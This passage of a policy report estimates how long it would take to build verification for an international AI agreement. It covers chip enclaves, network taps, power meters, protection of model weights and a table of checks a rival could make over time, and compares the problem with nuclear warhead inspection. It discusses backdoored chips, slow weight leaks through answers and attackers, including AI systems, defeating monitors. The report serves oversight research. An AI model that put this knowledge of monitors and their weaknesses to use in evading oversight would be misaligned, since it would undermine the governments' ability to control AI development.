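These times overlap, and some mechanisms depend on others. For example, software for re-running could be ready in two years but go unused for another four, until there is a data centre where both governments would let it run. The range for that data centre is wide because of doubts about today's chips. It might open fairly soon if guards and limits on outgoing data can make up for the chips' weaknesses, but it could take years of joint work if it needs new chips that neither government suspects of hiding a backdoor.

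The mechanisms for claim 5 may take longest to build. Scher and Thiergart, citing a RAND study of model security, warn that protecting weights against the most capable states could take many years. The mechanisms for claim 5 would also have to guard against the owner of the weights.

The ratings in Ansari's taxonomy of hardware mechanisms support the same conclusion. They use technology readiness levels, a nine-point engineering scale that runs from a basic idea to a system in regular use. Physical inspection and coarse power monitoring are in the top three levels. Proofs of training and chip-based meters are at levels two or three, so they look plausible but have no working prototype. These are the least mature mechanisms, and the ones treaties would need most. Even a top rating shows only that a working version exists somewhere, and doesn't establish that it would withstand a state's attempts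 to defeat it.

### From research to installation

The work has six stages: research, a prototype, adversarial testing, manufacture, installation and negotiation. Some research problems are still open. For example, nobody has a complete method for using the data passing between a cluster's chips to confirm that the cluster ran only the declared workload. Baker and colleagues found that most of these open problems were receiving little or no work in early 2025. Several security experts they interviewed said they don't normally study situations like this one, in which the chip designer, manufacturer and owner might all be working together against the verifier.

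Some mechanisms have prototypes. Enclaves have run real safety tests on small models, but the gateway Cankaya and colleagues propose for recording a data centre's traffic is still a schematic design.

*Adversarial testing*, in which specialists try to defeat the equipment, is hard to schedule because it has no natural end. A device might survive a year of public attacks and still contain a flaw that an intelligence agency has found and kept secret. The record of commercial chips is discouraging, as Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's enclave and related security technologies. For adversarial testing, Baker and colleagues suggest an international competition or tests by intelligence agencies.

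*Manufacturing* time depends on how much precision the rival wants. Putting a sensor on every data-centre AI chip would mean making millions of devices, which Scher and Thiergart think could take from many months to a couple of years. One sensor per server rack would require far fewer devices, but the measurements would have larger errors. The most thorough network taps would also require manufacturers to redesign the equipment that connects AI chips, some of which comes in the same package as the chip.

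*Installation* looks manageable by comparison. At eight chips per server, the hypothetical project's 100,000 chips would fill 12,500 servers. Ten teams that each fitted and checked 20 servers a day would finish in about three months. They would have to switch off some servers while they worked, and both governments would want to observe the work.

These estimates cover negotiation less than any other stage. Scher and Thiergart assume that the political will exists, and Koopmanschap and Barten exclude legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes from their analysis. A dispute about who may enter a building could take longer than designing a sensor.

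Some stages can overlap. Suppose research and a prototype take two years, testing one year, manufacture one year, installation six months and negotiation three years. Done one after another, these stages would take seven and a half years, but if the governments negotiate during the research and testing, the total falls to four and a half. An agreement could also be signed before the technology is ready. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have a treaty body develop better verification methods after states had signed.

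Manufacturing hardware before testing it is riskier, particularly for features inside AI chips, because nobody can repair most flaws after the chips leave the factory. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and power meters would be much cheaper to replace if they proved faulty, so governments could reasonably order some before testing is complete.

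Cankaya's design separates recording from checking, which allows another overlap. The rival could start collecting hashes of the project's traffic as soon as the taps worked, while engineers were still building the auditing room. If the project kept the original data, samples from those early months could be checked in the room later. Collecting hashes of training records is even more urgent.

### What the rival could check, and when

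The timetable below is an inference from these sources, not a published forecast. It assumes that the project admits inspectors on the first day and that both governments start building at once. The middle column uses the optimistic end of the estimates.

| Claim | At once | After one year | After three years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Declared code and data | Inspectors read the code and search the data, and the project hashes its old records | Repeats of a few segments in a guarded room | Random repeats from a whole frontier run |
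| 2. Declared tests | Inspectors watch the tests being repeated | Tests on a jointly guarded server, if the model fits | Tests of large models on hardware both sides trust |
| 3. Only that checkpoint, only for research | Spot checks of machines, and interviews | Repeats of requests from the project's own logs | Repeats of requests recorded at the cable |
| 4. Safeguards on every output | Code review and planted attacks | Repeats of logged classifier decisions | An independent count of outputs to compare with the records |
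| 5. Weights stay, tests run offline | Guards, cameras and unplugged cables | Trial taps on the outside cables | Sampling that limits slow leaks through answers |
| 6. No other frontier training | A count of declared chips, with unverified ones switched off | Power meters and slow links between groups | Fuller accounting of chip time, and tracking of new chips |

Almost all the checks in the first column depend on people, and they expose the project's secrets far more than the later checks would. A government that refused such access might wait three years for a check it could accept, and during that time its rival would have little evidence about the model already in use.

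Even the checks that become available later would do little to establish the purpose in claim 3 or to find chips that a state hid before tracking began.

### What happened with nuclear warheads

Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem since the Cold War. An inspector can measure radiation to confirm that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead, but a detailed measurement would reveal secrets of the warhead's design. Information barriers are devices, such as CIVET, that show only a pass or fail result. The warhead's owner worries that the device will leak the measurement, and the inspector worries that someone has rigged it to show a pass.

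The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such equipment from 1996 to 2002 under the Trilateral Initiative. They developed prototypes and a model agreement, but no regular inspections followed. In 2007 Britain and Norway began the UK–Norway Initiative, which studied how a country without nuclear weapons could help verify that another had dismantled a warhead. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles. Norway played the nuclear-armed state, Britain sent the inspectors, and a radioactive cobalt source stood in for the warhead. The two countries also jointly developed an information barrier, which they kept simple so that both could understand and examine it.

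The electronics remained hard to trust. In 2019 the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser described an information barrier built around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II home computer. Probably no one in 1975 had hidden a backdoor in it for use in future warhead inspections, and it is simple enough to examine because it has only a few thousand transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100. No treaty has yet relied on an information barrier to identify a warhead. The American and Russian treaties mostly dealt with missiles, bombers and launchers, which are easier to count.

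Progress could be faster with AI. Researchers can buy the same chips that developers use and attack them openly, whereas few people are ever allowed to measure a real warhead. Companies also want enclaves and repeatable calculations for commercial reasons, and Cankaya's design would let each government rely on its own processors. Nuclear verification was slow partly because no treaty in force required anyone to finish the equipment. When governments want an agreement, verification can advance quickly. Harack and colleagues note that new ways of verifying missiles towards the end of the Cold War helped to make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible.

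Other differences make the warhead researchers' task easier. A warhead design can stay in service for decades, and an information barrier has to run only one or two fixed checks on it. An AI project may change its software every week and its chips every few years, so the machines in the auditing room must be far more flexible. On balance, a power meter or a simple tap could plausibly take far less time to build than the warhead equipment, but a general-purpose computer that both governments trust might not.

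### AI development in the meantime

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that the length of tasks AI systems can complete was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold in a year and 512-fold in three. A system that can now do a day's work by itself could then do about two years' work. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but the safety case that two governments start with would probably be out of date well before the slower mechanisms were ready. Equipment built for only one model or test would therefore be a poor investment.

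Training also becomes more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. In three years, the 5,000 chips that the hypothetical project cannot account for could do what would take 135,000 similar chips today. A gap that the rival can tolerate at the start of an agreement may therefore be much too large by the time the accounting works. This matters less if the rival cares only about the most advanced models, because those will have advanced too.

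Better AI would also help people attack the verification system. The RAND study of model security describes the most serious kind of attack as involving about 1,000 people over several years, with a budget of up to $1 billion. Scher and Thiergart suggest that such an operation might one day use 100,000 AI systems as good as human experts. The verifier could also use AI, for example to look for flaws in a tap or to examine records inside a sealed room. Baker and colleagues point out that an AI auditor's memory can be wiped afterwards, unlike a human inspector's. But attackers can adopt a better model immediately, whereas replacing a flawed device in thousands of servers takes months.

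Governments can put verification features into new chips relatively easily while a few companies make nearly all of those chips. Ansari argues that this period may last only about as long as the features take to develop. If manufacturing spreads to more countries before the features are ready, more governments and companies will have to cooperate.

### The talks and the money

The diplomacy is at an early stage. After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Talks like these could settle which facts the two governments would share after an accident. They are far from letting foreign inspectors read a frontier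 project's code, and even further from the emergency that Scher and Thiergart assume.

Funding has been small relative to the problem. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder, gave $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, according to Baker and colleagues. Longview Philanthropy announced that it expected to give $2–10 million in 2025 for mechanisms built into hardware, though not all of it for verification. Philanthropic gifts also partly funded Baker and colleagues' study at RAND. By 2026 there was some public support. The institute hosting Lucid Computing's testbed has government funding, and the US government's centre for testing AI has a joint research agreement with OpenMined.

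Scher and Thiergart rate re-running and tests in enclaves as "medium", which means that fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the technical problem in a year. If each expert cost $300,000, a team of 200 would cost $60 million, about fifteen times the FlexHEG grants of 2024. A government could easily afford several such teams at once, but hiring them might be harder. Cankaya says a shortage of people and disagreement about what to build are among the things holding the field back.
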